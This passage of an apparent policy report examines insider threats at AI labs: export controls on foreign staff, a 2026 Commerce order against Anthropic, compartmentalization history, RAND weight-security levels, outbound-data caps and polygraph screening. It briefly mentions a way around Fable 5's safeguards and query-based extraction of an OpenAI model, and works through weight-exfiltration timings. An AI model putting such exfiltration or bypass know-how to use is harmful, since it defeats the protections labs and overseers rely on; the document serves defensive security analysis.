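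A ban on Chinese citizens would have kept Ding away from Google's chip secrets, but it would not have stopped Alfozan, who is Saudi, or the American-born spies in Herbig's study.

How much a ban on Chinese citizens would reduce theft depends on how likely they are to steal compared with their colleagues, which nobody has measured. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 250 of them Chinese citizens. If the Chinese citizens were ten times as likely to steal as their colleagues, a ban would remove 77 percent of the expected thefts. If they were twice as likely, it would remove 40 percent. Either way, nearly all of the 250 people excluded would be honest, and the other 750 would keep the same access.

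A ban also does more harm to an AI lab than to a weapons laboratory, because AI labs hire so many of their staff from abroad and the researchers they exclude can join a competitor. Senator Martin Heinrich told the 2025 hearing that international students earn 60 percent of American computer science doctorates. A rule covering every foreign person would also shut out Canadian and British staff, whose governments share intelligence with Washington.

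On this evidence, a lab has good reason to take pressure on relatives seriously but little reason to think a ban is the best response. The case for a ban is strongest for the few jobs in which one person could copy the weights, but that argument supports very strict controls on anyone, of any nationality, who holds those jobs.

### How a conversation becomes an export

Federal law already restricts what some foreign employees may see. Suppose a supplier sends a US lab a manual containing technology that the Commerce Department controls for China but not for Britain. If an American engineer explains a page to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, even though it takes place in the United States. This is called a deemed export, and the lab needs a license beforehand. Showing the same page to a British colleague on a work visa counts as an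 export to Britain, so no license is necessary. If the Chinese colleague has a green card, the conversation is not an export.

The rule covers only technology that the government has chosen to control, and it excludes published research. No general rule now controls frontier model weights as such. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule created a category called 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials were to deny license applications by default, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the January rule.

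Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answer can be controlled technology even if the model is not. A foreign national employed to test whether an unreleased model can help someone make a chemical weapon may receive information that the rules restrict. The lab would then have made an export, even though no one opened a restricted file.

### Anthropic's foreign staff lose access

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went much further than the ordinary rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against hacking, three days earlier. The order included "foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*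 (2026).

Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate worry was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

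Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its foreign staff lost access to the products they had helped build, even though there had been no finding about any employee. A Canadian engineer was in the same position as a Russian one.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let selected American organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use the model that the company had kept from wide release but not the version with safeguards for the public. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports.

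The legal basis for the controls was shaky. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic negotiated rather than go to court, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes, and the controls ended before a court could rule on them.

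The doubts about remote access help a lab's customers more than its engineers, because customers receive answers to their questions while engineers may handle the source code and weights directly. If the government controlled the code and weights again, showing them to a foreign employee would fit the traditional idea of a deemed export.

The department may well try again. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026). Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information, a technology news site, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive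 order.

By early December 2026, the government had published no general rule on which models a lab's foreign staff may use. In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A BIS rule effective November 19 tightened controls on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' remote use of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also formally abolished 4E091, the export control category for model weights. Labs therefore have less standing law to follow than in January 2025, and more reason to expect a sudden order.

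Any lab could prepare for such an order fairly cheaply. It needs an accurate record of which employees are foreign persons and which models each can use, and a way to change their access without cutting off everyone else. Anthropic's trouble was mainly with its customers, whose nationalities it did not know, but a lab should know the nationalities of its own staff.

### What goes into a technology control plan

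Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have used technology control plans to handle deemed exports for decades. A plan sets out an organization's written rules on who may reach export-controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel want every frontier lab to have a plan if its foreign staff might encounter controlled information.

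Besides signing the plan, management has to give the person in charge of it the authority to delay an experiment. Otherwise, a research team with a deadline will go ahead without a license. The plan's physical rules cover rooms and screens, because showing someone a whiteboard can release technology as easily as sending them a file. When a team meets to discuss a controlled result, someone has to know who in the room is allowed to hear it.

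Of an AI lab's access rules, those for information security differ most from practice in older industries. A weapons contractor can log who opened a drawing, but an AI model can produce the equivalent of the drawing when someone asks for it. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. The logs deter misuse and help the lab find violations, which it can report to the government voluntarily. They are also sensitive, because if an answer contains controlled technology, a foreign employee on the security team who reads it in the logs has received that technology too. A lab should limit who can read the logs, and it could use software to flag answers on weapons, pathogens and hacking that an export specialist needs to review.

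Labs can screen personnel using Khawam and Schnabel's three grades. They borrowed the middle grade's review of "substantive contacts" from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military technology. Under ITAR section 126.18, nationality alone does not prohibit access. The section permits some transfers to employees of approved foreign companies if the employer relies on a clearance from the host government or screens the employees for substantive contacts with certain countries. These include continuing contact with a country's ordinary nationals as well as contact with its agents. An American lab can't use the section to avoid getting a license, but it can use the same screening questions.

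The questions are better than a nationality rule because they apply to anyone. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist who received payments from a Chinese talent program, would have had to answer yes. But if a lab counted every call to a parent in Shanghai as continuing contact with a Chinese national, it would in effect have a nationality rule. Contact with officials, payments and promises to share work are much better grounds for refusing access. A lab should also ask about any foreign government, because the ITAR list of countries is too short. It omits Saudi Arabia, so a form based on it would not have required Alfozan to disclose the royal contact that prosecutors allege.

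Training should use examples such as the supplier's manual to teach staff to recognize a release before it happens. To evaluate itself, a lab could choose twenty employees every quarter and compare what they can open with what the plan allows. This check would find problems like OpenAI's shared code repository.

A plan reduces the need for licenses but does not eliminate it. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will go elsewhere. The lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. Exceptions in the Commerce Department's rules let nationals of partner countries receive some technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. ITAR is stricter, because the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals.

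A lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under Commerce's rules or under ITAR. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests designed to extract weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work. This restricts access by nationality, but it affects few jobs and follows from a legal prohibition.

### What discrimination law allows

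Federal employment law limits how far a lab can go beyond those prohibitions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids national-origin discrimination in hiring, firing and job conditions, which would include access to important work. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that requiring American citizenship is not automatically national-origin discrimination. A rule against citizens of one particular country is much harder to defend, because it distinguishes among foreigners by where they come from.

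A second law, the Immigration and Nationality Act, bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. Those workers may still have a claim under Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era statute that federal courts in California have applied to discrimination against non-citizens.

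Both of the newer laws make exceptions for government security requirements. An employer may insist on citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, and Title VII exempts jobs covered by a federal security program. A lab's private belief that Chinese citizens are risky fits neither exception. Anthropic could cite a legal order when it cut off its foreign employees' access in June. If it had kept them out after June 30, it would have had to justify the decision without one.

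Employers have faced legal claims that they treated export law as general permission to favor Americans. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents, including a request for a foreign passport. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed export rules prevented it from hiring refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation.

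For a job that involves controlled technology, a lab can ask every candidate whether they belong to any of the groups that export law treats as US persons. A candidate who answers yes does not need to say which group. Only those who answer no need to give a nationality, so the lab can determine whether it needs a license. The lab should keep this question separate from the standard form used to verify a new employee's right to work, because combining the two was part of the Justice Department's complaint against General Motors.

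Under these laws, a lab can still refuse nearly everyone access to model weights, investigate foreign payments and forbid outside jobs, so long as it applies the same rules to someone from Ohio as to someone from Wuhan. It must also be careful with rules that sound neutral. For example, refusing access to anyone with close relatives in China would exclude mostly people of Chinese origin, and a court could treat it as discrimination unless the lab showed a strong business need.

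### Three engineers

Three hypothetical engineers work at the same lab. Lin, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, makes training runs more efficient. Hughes, a British citizen also on a work visa, tests whether unreleased models can help with biological weapons and hacking. Carter, an American born in Denver, runs the servers that store the model weights and has disclosed a paid position advising an investment fund owned by a foreign government.

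| Material | Lin | Hughes | Carter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished training code | Yes, for assigned projects | Only what the tests require | No, the job does not need it |
| Unreleased model with safeguards, with logging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased model without safeguards, for weapons tests | No | Yes, except tests likely to produce military technical data, which need government approval | No, the job does not need it |
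| Supplier's manual controlled for China but not Britain | Only with a license | Yes, if the work requires it | Yes, if the work requires it |
| Raw model weights | No, the job does not need them | No, the job does not need them | Not until the lab has decided about the advisory post |

Carter faces the most serious decision of the three, although export law places no restrictions on Carter, an American. The lab can ask Carter to give up the advisory post or move to a job without custody of the weights. Lutnick's letter of June 12 would instead have cut off Lin and Hughes and left Carter's access unchanged.

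Lin's restrictions come from two sources, and the lab should record them separately. Export law bars Lin from the manual and the weapons tests. The lab's own rule bars Lin from the weights, and that rule would be discriminatory if an American doing the same job could download them. If Lin received a green card next month, the legal restrictions would end that day, although Lin's relatives and knowledge would be the same, and the lab's rule would still apply.

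The hardest risk to control is what Lin knows, because Lin can't do the job without knowing the lab's training methods. If Chinese officials threatened Lin's parents, the lab would most likely learn of it only if Lin reported it. An employee who expects to lose a job and a visa for reporting a threat has a strong reason to stay silent. The plan should include a written promise that no one will lose their job solely for reporting a threat, and name someone who can move the employee to less sensitive work at the same pay and contact the FBI.

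## Limiting what each employee can reach

Nobody can force Lin, the engineer with parents in China, to hand over a file that Lin can't open. Access limits work against spies, frightened employees and careless talkers alike, so the employer doesn't have to guess beforehand who is which. Groves, who cleared people he had doubts about, depended heavily on such limits and later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security".

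### How Groves divided the work

According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Manhattan Project's rules limited people's access to what their jobs required, and required managers to split employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. These restrictions applied regardless of rank. House leaders received an explanation of the project in February 1944, when it needed at least $600 million for the coming year.

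The Army extended the policy from laboratories to factories. Officials divided the plant blueprints so that nobody who held one could see much of the whole. Suppliers could not make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers spread their orders for raw materials among several firms. Some workers at Oak Ridge got a plausible but false account of what their plant produced.

Laboratories exchanged information by written agreement. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. Information had to benefit work at both laboratories. They named the people allowed to talk and ruled out several subjects, including production reactors and schedules. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

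Groves thought the policy also sped up the project because it made people "stick to their knitting". Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. He was trying to get enormous factories running on schedule, so he had reason to worry about physicists getting drawn into each other's problems.

### The exception at Los Alamos

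Groves first planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. He backed down because many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion inside the laboratory and accepted tight controls on outside contact.

Oppenheimer set out rules for sharing information in a memo of June 21, 1943, which Wellerstein describes as a middle ground between the open exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's policy. People could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release particular items, division leaders could grant general access, and the library kept a list of who had seen what. He did not regulate conversation, though he urged everyone to think before speaking.

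The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information.

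In return, the staff gave up much of their freedom and privacy. Until the fall of 1944 they could leave the area only in emergencies. Censors read their mail, and security officers listened to some of their long-distance calls. The Nuclear Museum describes the openness as an exception that stayed "inside the fence". An AI lab can't make the same trade, because its researchers go home every evening to a city where many people from other labs also live.

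### What the secrecy cost

In the best-known estimate of the harm from compartmentalization, Leo Szilard told a Senate committee on December 10, 1945, that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. According to Leviero's *New York Times* article *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard thought American scientists should have realized by the fall of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. He said they missed it because nobody was in a position to put the pieces together. British scientists, who could talk to each other, worked it out and told the Americans in the middle of 1941. Szilard believed that without the delay, the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

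The Associated Press story on the hearing blamed the Army, but the Army did not take over until 1942, after the delay Szilard described. Civilians imposed the secrecy of 1940 and 1941. The National Defense Research Committee, which oversaw the uranium research, had required strict compartmentalization since June 1940. Lyman Briggs, who ran its uranium committee, locked the British findings in his safe without showing them to his own members, as the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant discovered when he came to the United States to ask why nobody had responded. Szilard's testimony is therefore good evidence against what Briggs did but weak evidence against Groves. The figure of eighteen months is also Szilard's own guess, and he had quarreled with Groves for most of the war.

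Other scientists objected to the policy itself. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that working under it was like doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had worked at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had needed to be unrelenting, but said that this had wasted the project's talent and time.

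The clearest example of harm involves safety. Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring uranium-235, and that the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting to find out why. The Army resisted because it wanted to keep everything about the bomb at Los Alamos. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

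The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and had concluded that so much would never collect in one place at the plant. But uranium-235 dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with a small fraction of that amount, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. The reaction can release enough radiation to kill the people nearby. The physicists at Los Alamos knew about this danger, but the people running the plant did not.

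Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain. A lieutenant told him that the colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that nobody could follow the rules without understanding the physics, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told it. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then redesigned the process, using cadmium to absorb neutrons and spacing the containers farther apart.

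Feynman also ran a group of young soldiers who did calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got special permission for him to tell them. They began working nights and inventing better methods, and went from solving three problems in nine months to solving nine in three months. Some of this ninefold gain had other causes, since Feynman had just replaced a manager who was neglecting the group, and they had also found a way to run several problems at once. Both stories come from a comic lecture he gave thirty years later, so the details may be exaggerated.

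The official who decides what someone needs to know may not understand the work well enough to judge. An AI lab could repeat the Oak Ridge mistake if it didn't let the people who test models for dangerous abilities know how a research team had trained those models.

### Whether openness let the spies do more damage

Los Alamos had the most open discussion and suffered the worst losses, which seems to support Groves's case for compartmentalization. Fuchs and Hall could both attend the colloquium because they were scientists there. Hall was a teenager on an experimental team, yet he gave the Soviets a description of the whole weapon. Under rules like those limiting what Chicago and Los Alamos could share, he might have known only his own measurements.

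But the compartmentalized sites leaked too. Koval spied at Oak Ridge and Dayton. In 1944 a scientist at Berkeley told Soviet officials about reactors and the newly arrived British mission, and a Soviet agent collected considerable technical information from employees of the Chicago laboratory. Fuchs handed over the gaseous diffusion work while he was in New York, before he went to Los Alamos. At Los Alamos he worked on the theory of implosion, so he would have needed much of what he passed on even under Groves's strictest rule.

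Greenglass worked at the same laboratory as Fuchs and Hall, but Groves's compromise excluded him from the colloquium because he was a machinist. He gave away far less than they did, partly because he saw less and partly because he lacked the training to understand what he did see.

Openness probably made each spy at Los Alamos more valuable to the Soviets, Hall most of all, but it did not cause the spying. It also had a benefit that is hard to separate from the losses. In the summer of 1944 the laboratory learned that its simpler design would not work with plutonium from the reactors, and it reorganized around implosion within weeks. The change would have been much slower if the staff had known only their own parts of the problem.

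Koval's case also shows a weakness in compartments. Groves divided people by subject, but a radiation safety officer has to go wherever there is radiation. At an AI lab, the people who maintain servers, manage passwords or respond to security incidents also need access across compartments.

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor maintaining computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. The job let him reach and copy files that had nothing to do with maintenance. Newspapers began publishing them in June 2013.

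Within weeks the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule, under which a system administrator could no longer copy data to a portable drive alone. In August he said the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 percent, mostly by automating their work. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the leaks, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that trusted insiders could pose real threats. According to the article, two authorized people must now approve decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks, and independent auditors look for violations.

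The reforms were hard to carry out. In a 2016 report that the *New York Times* obtained the following year, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. The agency could not establish how many there had been at the start because the spreadsheet listing them had become corrupted. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking classified material home for about twenty years, including the three years after Snowden's leaks. Prosecutors did not show that he gave any of it to anyone.

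Two-person approval is still worth having because a thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. But it doesn't protect access routes that don't require it, and an approver who says yes to every request adds little beyond a record of the request. A lab that wants to cut privileged access should start with an accurate list of who has it.

### Keeping weights in few places

An AI lab has one advantage over the NSA because few of its employees ever need to read its most valuable file, the model weights. RAND focused on weights partly for this reason. Many researchers and engineers have to know a model's architecture, which is a small amount of information, but most people who use the weights need only the model's answers. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs would not require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model.

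RAND's first step is to limit copies of model weights. At SL2, a lab keeps weights on servers and never on laptops. At SL3, it keeps them in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies for convenience.

Feynman showed at Los Alamos that an extra copy of a secret document can undermine the protection of the original. The laboratory's library kept its secret documents in a vault with armed guards. After the war, an official named Frederic de Hoffmann got tired of going back and forth to the library and had them all copied into nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman guessed that de Hoffmann would use a mathematical constant as the combination, and the digits of *e* opened all nine cabinets.

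RAND then matches the number of people to the kind of access. The figures below are its suggestions for SL3.

| How people work with the weights | What they can take out | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Send the model text and get text back | The model's answers | Staff and customers |
| Adjust the model through functions the security team has approved | Limited numerical results | Trusted researchers |
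| Run any code on a server with capped output | A small monthly quota of data | Up to 100 people |
| Work freely in a room with no network connection | Nothing electronic | Up to 50 people |
| Copy the complete weights | Everything | Up to 20 people, with approval each time from several others, including a senior executive |

The approved functions need close scrutiny. Even a function that reveals a single number from the weights is unsafe, because an engineer can call it a trillion times. Letting researchers choose how the model scores itself is also unsafe, because they could design scores that reveal the weights piece by piece.

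At least two people have to approve any change to the code that guards the weights, with no emergency bypass. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose a change and approve it overnight.

These measures would slow down some researchers, including those working on safety. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) needs full access to the weights, so it meets none of the SL3 conditions. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people can reach them, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Better software should narrow the disagreement, since researchers who can run an experiment through an approved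 function have less reason to ask for the weights themselves.

### A cap on outgoing data

Another defense takes advantage of the file's size. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and the lab stores each in one byte, or eight bits. The whole file is then 8 trillion bits. If the connection out of the system carries at most 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, copying it takes

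8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

Transferring a terabyte at 1 megabit a second takes about 93 days. An alarm that takes a week to produce a response is adequate at that speed, but useless if the connection is fast enough to finish the transfer before the response.

A thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND warns that models still work reasonably well when each parameter is cut to four bits, and that part of a model could be enough because many models consist of separate sections that handle different inputs.

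| What the thief copies | Bits | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 8 trillion | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The full model at four bits per parameter | 4 trillion | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 1 trillion | under 3 hours | 12 days |

RAND therefore suggests assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, and proposes much stricter caps. For researchers running their own code at SL3, its example limits total output to less than 1 percent of the weights a year, or under 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model like this one. It also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of about 50 accounts, or 600 gigabytes a year in total. Under that quota, no single researcher could steal the model quickly, but several working together could take a useful part of it within months. A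 lab should set the total first and then divide it among the accounts.

The cap is hardest to apply to the servers that answer customers. At SL4, RAND wants the hardware to limit all outgoing data to about 5 percent of the weights a year. For the one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or some 400 tokens of plain text, enough for perhaps twenty people to chat with the model at once. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether caps can work without crippling legitimate use. Caps look practical now for research clusters and storage, where little data has to leave. A public service needs other protection, such as hardware that can send out only answers.

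Even a strict cap doesn't cover a copy of the weights stored somewhere else, a drive that someone carries out of the building, or an approved transfer to a new data center that an insider redirects. A patient thief could stay under the limit for months unless someone monitors the total. A cap also doesn't stop outsiders from learning about a model by sending it queries. AI Frontiers notes that researchers have extracted part of one of OpenAI's models this way.

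Capping outbound bandwidth does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. At 1 megabit a second, a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method takes less than a tenth of a second to send. Even if each of the 2,000 pages that Ding took from Google had been 100 kilobytes, sending them all would have taken under half an hour.

### What the labs say they do

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place. They included two-person approval for access to weights and what it called preliminary limits on the rate at which data could leave its systems. The security standard it was meeting did not cover sophisticated insiders, including employees who could access the systems that process weights. In August 2026, the company still judged its measures insufficient against such insiders.

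OpenAI tightened its access rules at about the same time. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company was keeping some of its technology on offline computers, requiring fingerprint scans to enter some rooms, and blocking unapproved internet connections. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it also keeps its weights out of the shared code repository.

Google has mostly published goals. One of the steps in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 would prevent people outside the core research team from reaching raw weights on their own authority. A revision in February 2025 adopted RAND's security levels and recommended higher ones for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Neither version gives the number of employees who can reach Gemini's weights.

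All three companies describe the kinds of measures RAND recommended, but outsiders have little way to check how thoroughly the companies apply them. The NSA had also announced good measures, and it took an inspector general with access to its systems to find the gaps.

### Sharing ideas within a project

Algorithmic secrets need a different arrangement, because researchers can't improve a training method that their colleagues won't describe to them. The *Financial Times* also reported that while OpenAI was developing o1, which was code-named Strawberry and released in September 2024, staff on the project had to make sure a colleague was inside the "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Some employees found this made their work harder, since people tended to know either everything about a project or nothing.

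A tent is more like Los Alamos than Oak Ridge, because people talk freely inside it and keep quiet outside. It suits work that a few dozen people can do. If xAI's allegations are true, a tent would have limited Li to taking information about the projects he worked on. It would not have protected those projects, and he would have remembered them in his next job.

The rules have to cover software as well as conversation. If an internal AI assistant can search every team's code and notes, an employee outside the tent can get restricted information by asking it. The assistant should be able to open only what the person asking can open. The lab should end people's access when they leave a project, and lift the tent's restrictions once the idea is public or obsolete, which for some methods takes only weeks.

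Tents can reproduce the problem Szilard described, in which two teams each hold half of an idea. Compton suggested a remedy in December 1942, when he proposed exempting more responsible people from compartmentalization. A lab could let a handful of senior researchers see every project so they can notice when one team has solved another's problem. It could give a few safety staff the same access, so that someone like Segrè doesn't have to insist on a visit. A foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit these people, so the lab should keep the group small and give every member its deepest vetting.

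## Monitoring employees after they are hired

Fuchs and Ding both began stealing secrets after they were hired, too late for a pre-employment background check to catch them. To know whether someone is still trustworthy, an employer has to keep checking. One of the atomic program's first methods was the polygraph, or lie detector.

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers yes-or-no questions. The examiner compares the reactions to questions about spying or leaking with the reactions to control questions, which are meant to make anyone a little uneasy, and judges from the difference whether the person is lying. Someone afraid of being disbelieved can react the same way as someone with a secret, because the machine records physical reactions and doesn't detect lies directly.

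### Polygraphs at Oak Ridge

The Army first used the polygraph to stop theft. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge made bomb-grade uranium, which a worker could carry out in a pocket, and security officers had decided against body searches for everyone. In February 1946 Leonarde Keeler, the best-known polygraph examiner in the country, tested 690 people from the building that handled the final product. Nine admitted taking some of the product, 75 admitted stealing tools or supplies, 11 had hidden spills, and five thought they had told outsiders something valuable. According to Linehan's *The Oak Ridge Polygraph Program* (1990), 129 people in all confessed to something or reported a colleague. Linehan, a member of the polygraph examiners' association, adds that workers who expected a test returned so many stolen tools that one supervisor's inventory no longer balanced.

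People confessed because they believed the polygraph would expose them, so it was useful against theft whether or not it could detect a lie. In June 1947 an operations chief at Oak Ridge recommended using it only against theft. Sapirie (1947), in *Continued and Extended Use of the Polygraph*, advised against using it merely to repeat the FBI's work on character and loyalty. The program grew anyway. Russell Chatham, Keeler's former assistant, ran it with eleven examiners who could test up to 100 people a day. Staff who handled the final product took a test every three months, and others took one or two a year. The examiners now asked people whether they sympathized with communism and whether they intended to harm the project.

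The Atomic Energy Commission then counted the results of 6,058 tests from six months of 1952. The examiners noted significant reactions in 128 cases and could not interpret the charts in another 80. After reading the personnel files, officials granted or continued clearances for all 80 people with uninterpretable charts and for 102 of the 128 with significant reactions. Of the remaining 26, 17 were applicants who had lied on their forms in ways an ordinary investigation would have uncovered, and nine had committed minor offenses. The tests did not identify any members of subversive organizations, and they missed three people whose files contained serious falsehoods.

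Chatham's firm made much bigger claims, including that careless talk had fallen by 70 percent, but the commission found no data to support that figure. The firm also claimed that spies had penetrated other atomic sites but not Oak Ridge. The commission found no basis for this, and Koval had in fact spied at Oak Ridge, though he left before the testing began.

The commission ended the program in the spring of 1953. It expected only a marginal gain in security, and it worried about morale, recruitment and the unions because about 92 percent of its workforce worked for private contractors. It considered testing only people in the most sensitive jobs, but reasoned that a spy would then apply for a less sensitive job nearby. Linehan thinks the commission was wrong to stop, and cites a 1984 news report that 1,710 pounds of bomb-grade uranium had disappeared from Y-12 over three decades. The missing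 uranium is weak evidence of theft, because plants of that kind also lose uranium in pipes and waste, and measurement errors can make uranium appear to be missing.

### Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

The CIA kept using polygraphs, but they didn't catch Aldrich Ames, an officer in its counterintelligence staff. He began selling the names of its Soviet agents to Moscow in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He showed some signs of deception both times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994). Ames said later that the Soviets had advised him to get a good night's sleep and stay relaxed. The CIA's security office had learned about his lavish spending by 1990 but didn't follow it up properly. Passing the tests gave officials a reason to stop worrying about him, though his bank records would have been far more informative.

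Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow intermittently from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). In 25 years at the bureau, he took no polygraph test and went through one financial investigation, according to CBS News. The inspector general, Glenn Fine, blamed the FBI's weak internal security rather than great skill by Hanssen.

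It is unclear whether a polygraph would have caught Hanssen, since Ames passed twice during the same years. The FBI now requires one for employees with sensitive access but has had trouble deciding what to do about those who don't pass. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General examined tests from 2014 to 2016 and found that some employees with unresolved results kept their access for long periods without the required risk assessment.

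The polygraph did help to catch Harold Nicholson, but only by telling investigators where to look.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In 1999 the Energy Department proposed testing thousands of people at the nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Statement of Steven Aftergood*, Aftergood (1999) opposed the plan on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists. He quoted the director of Los Alamos, who reported "great anxiety" and expected trouble keeping and recruiting staff. The director also said he couldn't find unclassified work for thousands of people if they refused the test.

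At the government's request, the National Research Council reviewed the science in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The reviewers found 57 studies good enough to use, all of which tested people about a specific incident, usually a staged crime. Polygraphs did much better than chance in these studies, but the reviewers thought they were almost certainly less accurate at screening, where the examiner has no particular event to ask about.

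They then calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. They assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and considered this higher than real screening could achieve. An examiner can set the test to flag people readily or only when their reactions are very strong.

| | Spies | Other employees | Total |
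|---|---|---|---|
| **Set to catch most spies** | | | |
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| **Set to flag few innocent people** | | | |
| Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

At the first setting, an agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. At the second, eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access. Scientists at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, described the same problem with the Energy Department's plan in a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists. They noted that the department expected only 2 percent of people to test positive, and warned that a test tuned this way would miss more spies.

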